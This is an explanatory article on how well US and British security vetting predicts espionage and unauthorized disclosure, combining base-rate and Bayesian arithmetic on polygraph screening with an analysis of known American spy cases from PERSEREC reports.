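# How well security vetting predicts espionage and unauthorized disclosure

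## What security vetting is and why its success is hard to measure

Security vetting is the process by which a government decides whether to trust a person with secrets. It includes the investigation of the person's past, the decision itself and any later rechecks. A favourable decision usually leads to a security clearance, a formal finding that the person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. Governments vet people mainly to prevent espionage and unauthorized disclosure. Espionage means passing protected information to a foreign power, or trying to. Unauthorized disclosure is a wider term for giving such information to anyone not entitled to it, including the press and the public.

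The American system took shape after the Second World War, when the Truman and Eisenhower administrations set out to investigate the loyalty of federal officials. By 1993 more than 3.2 million government employees and contractors held clearances, according to *Personnel Security*, a chapter in the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report on US government secrecy. The United States has published more about its vetting than other governments, so most of what outsiders know about vetting comes from the United States.

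Vetting misses some people. *DOD Personnel* (2000), testimony by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, reports that American courts convicted 80 people of spying against the United States between 1982 and 1999. Of these, 68 were Defense Department employees, all of whom had been investigated and held clearances. The count leaves out any would-be spies whom vetting turned away, and without that number nobody can judge how well vetting works.

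### The path of one applicant

A defence contractor may want a newly hired engineer to work on a Top Secret project, but she cannot apply for a clearance herself. A government agency has to sponsor her. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a 2026 RAND Corporation guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides the rest of the process into a questionnaire, an initial screening, a background investigation, a decision and then continuing checks.

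The questionnaire covers her past homes, jobs, schooling, relatives, criminal record and much else. For decades it has been Standard Form 86 (SF-86). Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reported that its replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, has a section on marijuana separate from the one on other illegal drugs. Rollout began only in April 2026, and the investigating agency collected just over 300 of the new forms in the following three months, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform, plans to use the new form for all vetting by September 2027, but our engineer will probably still fill out the old one.

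Her agency then checks her credit, identity and citizenship, and looks her up in financial and police databases. If nothing alarming turns up, it may give her an interim clearance, which lets her see some classified material before the investigation is finished. Interim clearances are tempting because full ones take so long. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former CIA and National Security Agency (NSA) official cites a GAO finding that even the fastest 90 per cent of first-time Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average as of early 2025, against a goal of 114.

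The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out 95 per cent of background investigations, according to its *Personnel Vetting* page. An investigator checks the applicant's answers against records and interviews her about gaps and discrepancies. For a Top Secret clearance in the 1990s, the Moynihan Commission wrote, investigators also spoke to neighbours, former teachers, former spouses and past employers, and obtained medical and military records. However, when GAO examined a set of Defense Department investigations in 1999, the vast majority did not meet federal standards. Investigators had not always confirmed where people lived or worked, or whether they were citizens, but the department gave all of those people Top Secret clearances. Poor results from those years may therefore reflect careless investigations as much as any flaw in the idea of vetting.

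If she had applied to the CIA or the NSA, she would also have faced a polygraph test. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues note in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* that most agencies do not use one, though some intelligence and law enforcement agencies require it for certain posts. In the 1990s, a first test at the CIA or NSA covered espionage, sabotage and foreign intelligence contacts, along with drug use and crime.

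An adjudicator, a trained official who had no part in the interviews, reads the file and decides whether the applicant is eligible for access to classified information. Before she can see any, she must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information for her work. The agency can therefore withhold access from an eligible person until the job requires it, which limits how many people see a given secret. In 1997, however, the Moynihan Commission found that agencies seldom applied the need-to-know rule strictly outside a few special programmes. When the rule is applied loosely, a person cleared by mistake can do more harm.

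Until recently our engineer would have gone through a reinvestigation, a repeat of the background investigation, every five to ten years. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended reinvestigations for cleared contractors in April 2026, and DCSA stopped offering them to everyone else, with a few exceptions, at the end of June. Continuous vetting has replaced them. It uses automated checks of records on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. She must also submit a new questionnaire every five years, and report certain changes in her life and worrying behaviour by colleagues. The Performance Accountability Council put coverage at 78 per cent in mid-2026 and expects to reach everyone in September 2028, with some holders of public trust and low-risk jobs still to be enrolled. Walsh and colleagues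 write that the system already covers all federal employees, contractors and service members, but the Council's figures are more recent. Nearly all the published research on American vetting is about the older system.

Britain's system also has several levels. Government Digital and Data's *The vetting process* lists the lowest, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, as four checks of identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record, which mostly confirm facts. Posts with more sensitive material need a higher level, such as the Security Check or, above it, Developed Vetting, which includes a personal interview. The British government's *DV guidance pack for applicants* describes the interview as voluntary, but anyone who declines it cannot get the clearance. In both countries, the deeper levels of vetting depend heavily on what applicants are willing to disclose about themselves.

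### What adjudicators look for, and why

American adjudicators use the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), still the standard in 2026, issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy. The 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that reduce it. For example, a debt counts for less if it followed a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off.

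Adjudicators weigh good and bad information together rather than adding up points, an approach the guidelines call the whole-person concept. They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was at the time and how likely it is to recur. They must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Even so, most people pass. The Moynihan Commission cited a 1993 study by the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in which more than 96 per cent of Defense Department decisions were favourable.

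Security vetting assumes that trouble in a person's past or present signals a later risk to secrets. In *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues set out the two strands of this theory guideline by guideline. One is about pressure, since a person with heavy debts, close relatives abroad or an embarrassing secret may be easier to bribe or coerce. The other is about character. Someone who drinks at work, uses illegal drugs or breaks the law may be careless with other rules too. Dishonesty during vetting counts heavily against applicants because the process relies on their own answers, and the Security Executive Agent adds that lying on purpose "may be predictive" of how a person will protect secrets. Loyalty is harder to assess because, according to the guidelines, "there is no positive test for allegiance," only negative signs.

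*Personnel Security Research* (Flyer, 1986), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, found that the only support for the theory behind vetting was anecdotes collected after the event. Many known spies had a history of alcoholism, drug use or money trouble, but so did an unknown and surely large number of people in sensitive posts who never spied. Flyer concluded that nobody could accurately predict which individual would betray secrets, and that one could at most identify groups at somewhat higher risk. Behavioural scientists had done little work on the subject at the time, so later research could overturn his conclusion.

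### Keeping out, deterring and catching

Vetting could protect secrets in three ways. It could keep risky people out, by rejecting them or discouraging them from applying. It could deter people who already have access, who may behave better because they expect someone to check their bank records or give them a polygraph test. And it could catch people who have begun to pass secrets. The guidelines serve more than one of these purposes. For example, old unpaid bills are relevant to whether to let an applicant in, whereas unexplained wealth in a serving officer may mean that a foreign service is paying him.

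Vetting can keep untrustworthy people out, catch those already inside, and deter others, but evidence that it does one of these is not evidence that it does the others. If an agency's polygraph examiners get many applicants to admit past drug use, that helps keep out future spies only if past drug use is related to later betrayal. It is not evidence that the same examiners would recognise someone who had been spying for ten years. Similarly, if automated checks find an employee's hidden bank account, they have helped catch someone, but this does not show whether the original investigation was worth its cost. Deterrence is the hardest to study because people who are deterred from spying leave no record. A researcher would have to compare staff who expect checks with similar staff who do not.

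People also disagree about what counts as success. A 1988 RAND report, *To Repair or Rebuild*, which the Moynihan Commission discussed, asked whether the system existed to stop the loss of secrets through espionage or to deal more generally with drinking, drug use and debt among cleared staff. An agency can do well at the broader task and still fail to detect spies.

### The terms for accuracy

Suppose a greengrocer taps 100 melons to find the ones that have gone bad inside, and ten of them have. The base rate, the share of a population that has the trait sought, is 10 per cent. He sets aside eight of the ten bad melons, so his tapping has a sensitivity of 80 per cent. The two bad melons he leaves on the shelf are false negatives. He also sets aside nine of the 90 good melons by mistake, a false positive rate of 10 per cent.

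In vetting, the base rate is the share of people who are or will become spies or leakers. Sensitivity is the share of those spies and leakers whom a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of loyal people it flags. A false negative is a spy or leaker whom the check passes. Vetting is largely a forecast, so it also needs predictive validity, which is how well information gathered at one time forecasts behaviour measured later. If the greengrocer taps melons on Monday to predict which will have rotted by Friday, the tapping has predictive validity to the extent that Monday's sounds correlate with Friday's rot.

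Security officials cannot check all their judgments, as the greengrocer can by cutting open all 100 melons, and their published figures measure other things. Under its goal of managing risk, the Performance Accountability Council tracks how many people continuous vetting covers and which agencies offer the new investigations. In mid-2026 it rated progress on that goal "poor" because of delays in improving continuous vetting. It gives no estimate of how many betrayers the system flags or how many loyal people it turns away.

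### Why nobody can simply count the successes

Rejected applicants never get access, so their files can't show whether refusing them was right. When Flyer wrote, under 3 per cent of military personnel and under 1 per cent of contractors were formally refused after a background investigation. But he estimated that about a third of the Army and Air Force recruits screened for the most sensitive jobs dropped out during that screening, before any background investigation began. Officials at one agency told the Moynihan Commission that about 10 per cent of applicants withdrew on their own, often because they could not afford to wait.

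These losses distort any study of the people who remain. If adjudicators turn away nearly everyone with very large debts, a researcher who follows the cleared staff will find few heavy debtors among them and may conclude that debt hardly matters, because the worst cases are missing. The armed forces offer a partial solution. Recruits who failed the screening could usually still enlist and serve in less sensitive jobs, so researchers can compare their later disciplinary records with those of recruits who passed. This comparison is informative about misconduct in general but hardly about espionage, since the rejected recruits had little access to secrets. Clearing a random sample of applicants regardless of what their files contained would give a direct answer, but a security agency would be very unlikely to agree to it.

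Undetected spies appear in the statistics as loyal staff. Flyer noted that no one could estimate their number or describe them. Sensitivity therefore cannot be calculated directly, because it is a share of all betrayers and the total is unknown. The known cases may also differ from the hidden ones. A spy who drinks, quarrels with colleagues and spends beyond his salary may be more likely to be caught than a careful one with tidy finances. If so, the files of caught spies make the usual warning signs look more common among spies than they are. Detection can also be circular, because investigators who look hardest at people with debts will find more of the spies who have debts. Flyer expected that accurate estimates of how far vetting reduces betrayal would "probably always be extremely difficult" to obtain. He still thought it sensible to fill sensitive posts with reliable people, and reasonable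 to believe that this would reduce the number of failures.

People also change after they receive a clearance. An investigator may correctly report that an applicant is loyal and solvent at 25, but fifteen years later the same person may have gone through a divorce, lost a promotion or come to think that the government is doing wrong. Counting a later betrayal as a failure of the first investigation blames the investigator for missing something that did not yet exist. But if it isn't counted, the first investigation can be judged only on betrayals that follow soon after hiring. Because people change, the Moynihan Commission wanted agencies to spend more of their effort on serving staff, especially those whom "changes or difficulties in their lives" had put at risk. Continuous vetting can detect changes that leave a trace in a database, such as an arrest or a missed loan payment, much sooner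 than checks made years apart, but it may miss a grudge or a change of conviction.

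## What a check can achieve when spies are rare

The results of vetting depend heavily on how rare spies are, even when its sensitivity and false positive rate are known exactly. When nearly everyone is loyal, a check that catches most spies and wrongly flags only a small share of loyal staff will still flag far more loyal people than spies. The arithmetic is the same for a polygraph test, a credit check or an interview.

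### From accuracy to the chance that someone is a spy

Suppose an agency checks N people and the base rate of spies is b. There are bN spies and (1 − b)N loyal staff. If the check has sensitivity s, it flags sbN of the spies. If it has a false positive rate f, it also flags f(1 − b)N of the loyal staff. Dividing the flagged spies by everyone flagged, N cancels out:

Chance that a flagged person is a spy = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

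The check passes the remaining (1 − s)bN spies and (1 − f)(1 − b)N loyal staff, so:

Chance that a passed person is a spy = (1 − s)b / [(1 − s)b + (1 − f)(1 − b)]

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence. Working with odds, here the number of spies per loyal person, is often quicker. A flag multiplies the odds by s/f, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f).

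The greengrocer's tapping has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, so a suspicious sound multiplies the odds that a melon is bad by eight. With ten bad melons and 90 good ones, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, and nearly half the melons he sets aside are bad. If only one melon in 1,000 were bad, the odds would rise from 1:999 to 8:999, and more than 99 per cent of the melons he set aside would be good.

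### Ten spies among 10,000 staff

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review the National Research Council wrote to advise the US government, works through a hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph test. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfection. This is deliberately generous, because the review considers real polygraph screening very unlikely to be that accurate. It then compares two settings of the test, one that fails people with even mildly suspicious results and one that fails only those with the most suspicious results.

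| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal staff flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies passed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal staff passed | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a passed person is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,245 |

At the sensitive setting, the test flags 1,606 people, eight of whom are spies. Dismissing them all would cost the agency 16 per cent of its loyal staff. At the strict setting, the test flags only 41 people and classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the staff correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies. Declaring everyone loyal without testing them would be correct for 99.9 per cent of the staff and would catch no spies, so the share of correct results is a poor measure of a check for something this rare.

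Less accurate tests would flag many more loyal employees in order to flag eight of the ten spies. A test with an index of 0.80 would flag 3,616 of them, and one with an index of 0.70 would flag 5,072, about half the workforce. The National Research Council warned readers not to take such numbers literally, because they come from a simple statistical model, but it expected any credible model to give results of the same order of magnitude. Its own notes give 1,664 false positives, rather than 1,598, for the sensitive setting.

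Someone who fails the same test in a criminal investigation is much more likely to be guilty, because a larger share of the people tested are guilty. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, 83 per cent of those who fail at the sensitive setting are guilty, as are 98 per cent of those who fail at the strict setting. A detective can therefore have good reason to trust a test that would be bad for screening employees.

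### What a pass is worth

Before the test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. A pass at the sensitive setting cuts that to about 1 in 4,200, a reduction of roughly three-quarters. A pass at the strict setting cuts it only to about 1 in 1,245, a reduction of a fifth. When a check flags few loyal people, the percentage reduction in risk from a pass is about equal to the percentage of spies the check catches.

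American agencies seem to have used something close to the strict setting. The National Research Council cited Defense Department figures in which 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph examinations, about 3 per cent, produced a significant response or substantive information. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, it tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1 per cent had results that it could not resolve. A test with an index of 0.80 catches about a quarter of the spies if it flags 3 per cent of people, and about 13 per cent of them if it flags 1 per cent. If 1 in 1,000 people tested is a spy, the chance that someone who passes is a spy is about 1 in 1,300 in the first case and 1 in 1,140 in the second.

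Even so, the review reports an impression, formed in talks with officials at several agencies, that many of them regarded a person who passed as "cleared" of suspicion. Such a person was almost certainly loyal, but that was nearly as true before the test.

### How rare are spies?

The National Research Council chose a base rate of 1 in 1,000 for illustration. Nobody knows the real rate, but public records allow a rough minimum. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for PERSEREC, describes 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences between 1990 and 2015. When they began, 37 held a clearance, 29 did not, and the status of one is unknown.

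Thirty-seven people in 26 years is about 1.4 a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* lists 4,249,053 people as eligible for access to classified information. That is about one new known case a year for every 3 million clearance holders. For someone who holds a clearance for 30 years, the chance of becoming a known case is about 1 in 100,000.

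The number of clearance holders is uncertain too. Only 2,865,402 of those eligible in 2015 had access, and using that number as the denominator gives about 1 in 67,000 per career. Official government-wide counts are also scarce, and the 2012 total of 4.9 million was only the third, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) later reported a fall from 5.1 million to just over 4 million in three years. By October 2019 the total was 4,243,937, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). The estimate ranges only from about 1 in 75,000, using the Moynihan Commission's 3.2 million for 1993, to about 1 in 120,000, using the later peak of 5.1 million.

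Herbig's cases include some people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, which makes espionage look more common than it was. But the 37 exclude six people who, after losing their access, used secrets they remembered or had kept. Adding them would raise the rate by about a sixth.

The larger problem is missing cases. Herbig had no doubt that the authorities had not made some cases public and that nobody had uncovered others. Discovery can take decades. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and she later worked as a lawyer for several US agencies. The public learned of the charges against her only in 2013. Kendall Myers of the State Department and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before their arrest in 2009. Someone who began spying in 2010 could easily have been missing from a study published in 2017.

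The estimate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore a minimum. If there were ten times as many spies as are publicly known, the rate would be 1 in 10,000 per career. For the rate to reach 1 in 1,000, about 3,700 clearance holders would have had to start spying in those 26 years, and only 37 of them are known. No one can rule that out, but it would mean that American counterintelligence had missed, or kept quiet about, 99 per cent of the spies.

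Of the 37, 26 held Top Secret clearances, although fewer than a third of clearance holders did in 2015. The rate per career is therefore about 1 in 45,000 for Top Secret holders and about 1 in 230,000 for people with lower clearances. This may be because foreign intelligence services want the most valuable secrets, or because investigators watch the most sensitive posts more closely.

These figures cover a whole career, which is the right period for judging an applicant. A polygraph test of serving staff can at best find the people who are spying at the time. If the known spies had been active for ten years on average, about 14 would have been active at any one time, or 1 in 300,000 clearance holders. Ten years is probably too long, because 38 per cent of the spies caught since 1978 were caught on their first attempt, according to research that the National Research Council cites.

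Other published figures give results of a similar size:

- GAO's count of 68 Defense Department spies convicted between 1982 and 1999, divided by the 3.2 million clearance holders of 1993, gives about 1 in 28,000 over 30 years. The period includes the 1980s, when unusually many Americans began spying.
- The National Research Council suggested starting from 139 known American spies between 1940 and 1994, then adding estimates for unreported and uncaught ones. It did not carry out the calculation. The known cases alone, divided by the same 3.2 million, give about 1 in 42,000, though some of those spies had no clearance.
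- The same review counted one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history.
- Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated the yearly chance of being an identified spy at 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents. He looked at the whole population and included commercial spying and illegal arms exports, so his figures are a poor guide to clearance holders.

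All of these are based on known cases, so their agreement does not tell us how many spies remain hidden.

### How the answer changes with the base rate

The next table keeps the accuracy of the two settings fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Flagged person is a spy (sensitive) | Flagged person is a spy (strict) | Passed person is a spy (sensitive) | Passed person is a spy (strict) |
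|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 124 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 1,245 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 12,450 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 420,000 | 1 in 124,500 |

If spies are ten times rarer, a flagged person is roughly ten times less likely to be a spy. At the floor estimate of 42 spies among 4.2 million clearance holders, a check with the accuracy of the sensitive setting would flag about 680,000 people, including 34 of the spies. Unauthorized disclosure is probably much more common than espionage, especially if it includes telling secrets to a spouse, so a flag for careless talk would be more likely to be correct.

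The same arithmetic applies to actual refusals. In the 2015 fiscal year, the CIA denied 8.5 per cent of the initial clearances it considered, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If 1 applicant in 10,000 would have become a spy, at least 849 of every 850 refused applicants would not have. The CIA has other reasons to refuse people, such as unreliability, but it can't justify most of its refusals by saying they kept out spies.

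### When a second check helps

An agency can run a second check on the people the first one flags and clear those who pass it. Suppose the second check is as accurate as the sensitive setting and its errors are independent of the first check's. Independence means that a loyal employee who fails the first check is no more likely than other loyal employees to fail the second, and that a spy who passes the first is no more likely than other spies to pass the second.

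Of the 1,606 people flagged, the second check would again flag six of the eight spies and about 256 loyal employees. About 1 in 41 people flagged twice would be a spy. A third independent check would leave about 46 people, five of them spies. A single test at its strict setting left 41 people, only two of them spies, so several independent checks can catch more spies than one strict test while flagging about as many people.

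Much of this gain disappears if the two checks' errors are not independent. A loyal employee who fails a polygraph test because tests make him anxious may well fail a second one for the same reason. In the extreme case, all 1,598 loyal employees who failed the first test fail again, and the agency learns nothing more about them. If half of them fail again, and the second check still flags six of the eight spies, the chance that a person flagged twice is a spy is only about 1 in 130. Vetting checks share many sources of error. A questionnaire, an interview and a list of references may all depend on what the applicant chose to disclose. An examiner who knows that a colleague found someone deceptive may be more inclined to agree.

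The agency could instead flag anyone who fails either of two checks. If the checks' errors were independent, this would catch 96 per cent of the spies. Passing both would also be much stronger evidence of loyalty, since only about 1 in 17,600 employees who did so would be a spy. But the agency would also flag about 2,900 loyal employees.

Repeating a test over the years works only if each attempt is a fresh chance to catch the spy. A test with an accuracy index of 0.80 that flags 1 per cent of people has about a 13 per cent chance of flagging a given spy, and three independent attempts would raise the chance of flagging the spy at least once to 34 per cent. A spy who can lie calmly in one year can probably do so again five years later, so the real figure would be lower. The National Research Council thought that three such tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed Hanssen before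 he had done considerable damage.

Doctors can follow an uncertain mammogram with a biopsy, which is far more accurate. The National Research Council knew of no comparable follow-up test for people who fail a polygraph. It also found no study that measured how much polygraph results added to a background investigation, and no agency with written standards for combining the two.

Another approach is to test only people already under suspicion because of other evidence, which raises the base rate. The Energy Department moved in this direction in October 2006, when it ended general polygraph screening of applicants and staff (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). Restricting tests to a broad category of sensitive jobs raises the base rate much less. Even among Top Secret holders, the career rate of 1 in 45,000 would mean about 9,000 false alarms for each spy flagged with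 the test at its sensitive setting.

### When one spy can do enormous harm

Defenders of a weak check can reply that a single spy may cost lives or give away a weapon design, so that catching even a few is worth many false alarms. Let H be the average harm prevented by flagging a spy and C the cost of wrongly flagging a loyal person. Leaving aside the cost of running the check, it is worthwhile when:

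H / C > f(1 − b) / (sb)

The right-hand side is the number of loyal people flagged for each spy flagged. At the sensitive setting, this is about 200 when the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and 20,000 when it is 1 in 100,000. If each false alarm cost $10,000, the check would have to prevent more than $2 million of harm per spy flagged in the first case and $200 million in the second. Some spies have surely done more damage than that, so the rarity of spies is not enough by itself to refute the reply.

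However, H is an average, and some spies do far more harm than others. The National Research Council noted that many of the 139 known spies were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell a few secrets. A weak check may mostly catch people like these. A spy trained by foreign handlers to beat the test is likely to do more harm and is also more likely to pass.

Flagging a spy also prevents no harm unless investigators then find out what he has done. As the National Research Council understood the Energy Department's process, further investigation almost always cleared people who had failed the polygraph but not confessed. If investigators identify only one in ten of the spies a check flags, the harm at stake must be ten times larger to justify the check, or $20 million and $2 billion in the examples above. False alarms can also do far more damage than wasting an investigator's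 time. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were effectively suspended for years.

A weak check can increase total harm if managers trust it too much. The strict setting leaves eight of the ten spies in place. If managers relax other precautions because everyone has passed, and each remaining spy does 25 per cent more damage as a result, this cancels the benefit of catching the other two.

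The reply is more convincing for applicants than for serving staff. Turning away a loyal applicant does the government little harm when others are just as good, so it can tolerate more false alarms when hiring baggage screeners than when hiring nuclear physicists. A check might also deter some people from spying even if it rarely caught anyone. The National Research Council thought this likely but found little scientific evidence on it. It advised against settling the policy with a full calculation of costs and benefits, because the estimates would be too weak. It favoured security measures that rely less on screening. Limiting how much any one employee can see or copy, for example, reduces the damage a spy can do after passing every check.

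## What the files of known American spies show

The fullest public record of American spies is a database kept by PERSEREC. The Defense Department created the centre in 1986, a year after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been selling codes to the Soviet Union since the 1960s. PERSEREC has published four unclassified reports on it. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered 117 people, and *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150. A third report in 2008 covered 173, and Herbig's 2017 study covered 209. The reports describe who spied, how they did it and how they were caught. They don't compare spies with loyal staff, so on their own they cannot show which traits set spies apart.

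### Who is in the database

The researchers worked from newspapers, books and court papers. They included people convicted of espionage or attempted espionage, people who killed themselves before their trial or sentencing was over, and people, such as defectors, who never faced trial despite clear evidence against them. The 2002 report added people charged with espionage but prosecuted for a lesser offence. By 2017 the researchers also included people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power, if they had collected information to pass to it. They excluded people who carelessly took secret documents home with no sign that they meant to pass them on.

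The growth from 117 people to 209 does not measure new crimes, because some of the 36 people added after 2008 had begun spying decades earlier and the definition of espionage had widened. Herbig uses "classic espionage" to mean giving protected national security information to a foreign government. About 95 per cent of people in the two groups who began before 1990 had done this, compared with 78 per cent of those who began later. The rest were mostly leakers, foreign agents, and people who broke export laws or stole trade secrets.

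Prosecution policy also determined who entered the files. From 1954 to 1976 a secret agreement let the CIA decide whether to refer its own employees' crimes to the Justice Department. Herbig and Wiskoff describe officials in those years who preferred to remove spies quietly, because a trial might reveal secrets. The Carter administration began to prosecute more readily in 1977, and laws passed in 1978 and 1980 made it easier to put suspects under surveillance and to protect secrets in court. These changes partly caused the surge of cases in the 1980s. The small number of CIA officers in the early files is weak evidence that the CIA had few spies.

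### How spies changed

Herbig groups people by the date they began spying, not the date of their arrest. The percentages for volunteers and payment leave out people for whom that information is missing. The clearance percentages are shares of everyone in the period, including people whose clearance status is unknown (nine across all periods).

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
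|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a Top Secret clearance | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| Held no clearance | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Under 30 | 38% | 56% | 16% |
| 40 or older | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |
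| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

The 1980s stand out because many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets and failed. Herbig and Wiskoff call them the "decade of the unsuccessful spy". People who began spying after 1990 were older, and three-quarters of them were civilians.

Motives are hard to code because most spies have several and many explain themselves only after their arrest. When Herbig counts every recorded motive instead of only the main one, money accounts for 28 per cent of the motives in the latest group and divided loyalties (putting another country or cause ahead of the United States) for 22 per cent.

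Coercion was the sole or main motive for just five of the 209 people, and all five began spying before 1980. The known cases give little support to adjudicators' worry about blackmail, but they don't refute it. Vetting may have kept out the people who were easiest to blackmail, or made others less vulnerable by getting them to disclose their secrets.

Financial checks in continuous vetting cannot find unexplained income if a spy earns nothing from spying. About half of the unpaid spies earned nothing because they were caught before they could deliver. Another quarter acted out of conviction and did not ask for money, and financial checks are unlikely to expose people like them. The checks might still find the debts that tempt other people to sell secrets.

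### Spying without a clearance

Someone with no clearance can't usually walk into a vault, but 62 of the 209 people had none when they began. Herbig records how they got their information, or what kind of information they had:

| Source or type of information | People |
|---|---|
| An accomplice with access | 21 |
| Unclassified information | 16 |
| Classified information remembered from an earlier job | 10 |
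| Stolen classified material | 5 |
| Unclassified information or technology under legal restrictions | 5 |
| False claim to have access | 2 |
| Documents kept after losing access | 2 |
| An accomplice's memory | 1 |

James Harper, for example, had an affair with Ruby Schuler, an executive secretary at a Californian defence contractor. Outside working hours she let him into her boss's office, where he copied papers classified Secret that were kept in a safe. He sold the copies to Polish intelligence for at least $250,000. Robert Hoffman had access to highly classified information during a 20-year Navy career. After retiring, he wrote down what he remembered about tracking submarines and left it in a hollow tree for an FBI operative posing as a Russian contact.

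The case of Randy Jeffries shows that withholding a clearance can do little to protect secrets if colleagues handle them carelessly. Jeffries had lost a job as an FBI clerk and gone through drug rehabilitation, and he had no clearance when he became a messenger for a firm that transcribed testimony for Congress. The firm still gave him classified pages to tear up. In 1985 he took a stack of them home and offered them to the Soviet military office in Washington.

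Most of the rise from 18 to 43 per cent in the share with no clearance comes from the wider definition of espionage, so it is weak evidence that spies had found a way around vetting. Herbig's list of the 62 includes four people who passed only unclassified or restricted information in the first period, one in the second and 16 in the third. They include members of a Cuban network in the United States and a physics professor who shared drone research with foreign graduate students. Without these 21 people, the share with no clearance is about 13 per cent in the first period, 27 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. The comparison is rough, because some of the cleared spies may also have passed only unclassified material, but it suggests little change since the 1980s.

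Some spies counted as having "no clearance" had been vetted earlier. The 12 people who relied on their memories or on documents they had kept all had legitimate access at one time. They spied after that access ended, when agencies had largely stopped checking on them. Herbig and Wiskoff suggested that agencies could keep running automated financial checks on such people for a time, with their permission.

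### Joining to spy, or turning later

Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy. Most spies decide later, when they have an opportunity and a need, so their first background investigation usually takes place before they have any intention of spying.

Benjamin Bishop began disclosing secrets late in his career. He was a 59-year-old retired Army lieutenant colonel, working in Hawaii as a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence. The rules required him to report foreign contacts, and he listed her but changed her name to a masculine form.

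There are exceptions, and some were very damaging. Edward Buchanan joined the Air Force in the 1980s planning to sell secrets, and investigators caught him while his clearance was still being processed. A Cuban intelligence officer recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to classified information, which he found at the State Department. James Clark had been spying for ten years when he applied for a clearance in 1986. He lied about his two decades in radical and Communist groups and received a Secret clearance, which the Army reaffirmed in 1992.

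People who join in order to spy may be more common than the files suggest, because they are much harder to catch than a young sailor who telephones an embassy to offer a manual for sale. A foreign service has trained many of them, and they have strong reason to avoid attention.

### Rechecks of people who were already spying

Herbig and Wiskoff counted at least six people who were vetted while they were spying, and concluded that vetting had not identified any of them. Reinvestigations ought to do better than first investigations, because the person may already have committed a crime. Yet James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations during seven years of selling documents to the Soviets and East Germans, despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant who led a spy ring in Germany, kept his Top Secret clearance in 1978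 although he had money he could not easily account for.

But one of the six cases is better evidence for rechecks than against them. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, volunteered to spy for the Soviets in 1988. Two years later a reinvestigation found his debts, and the Army withdrew his access to secrets, although nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998. Counting only the spies that vetting exposed would leave out this benefit.

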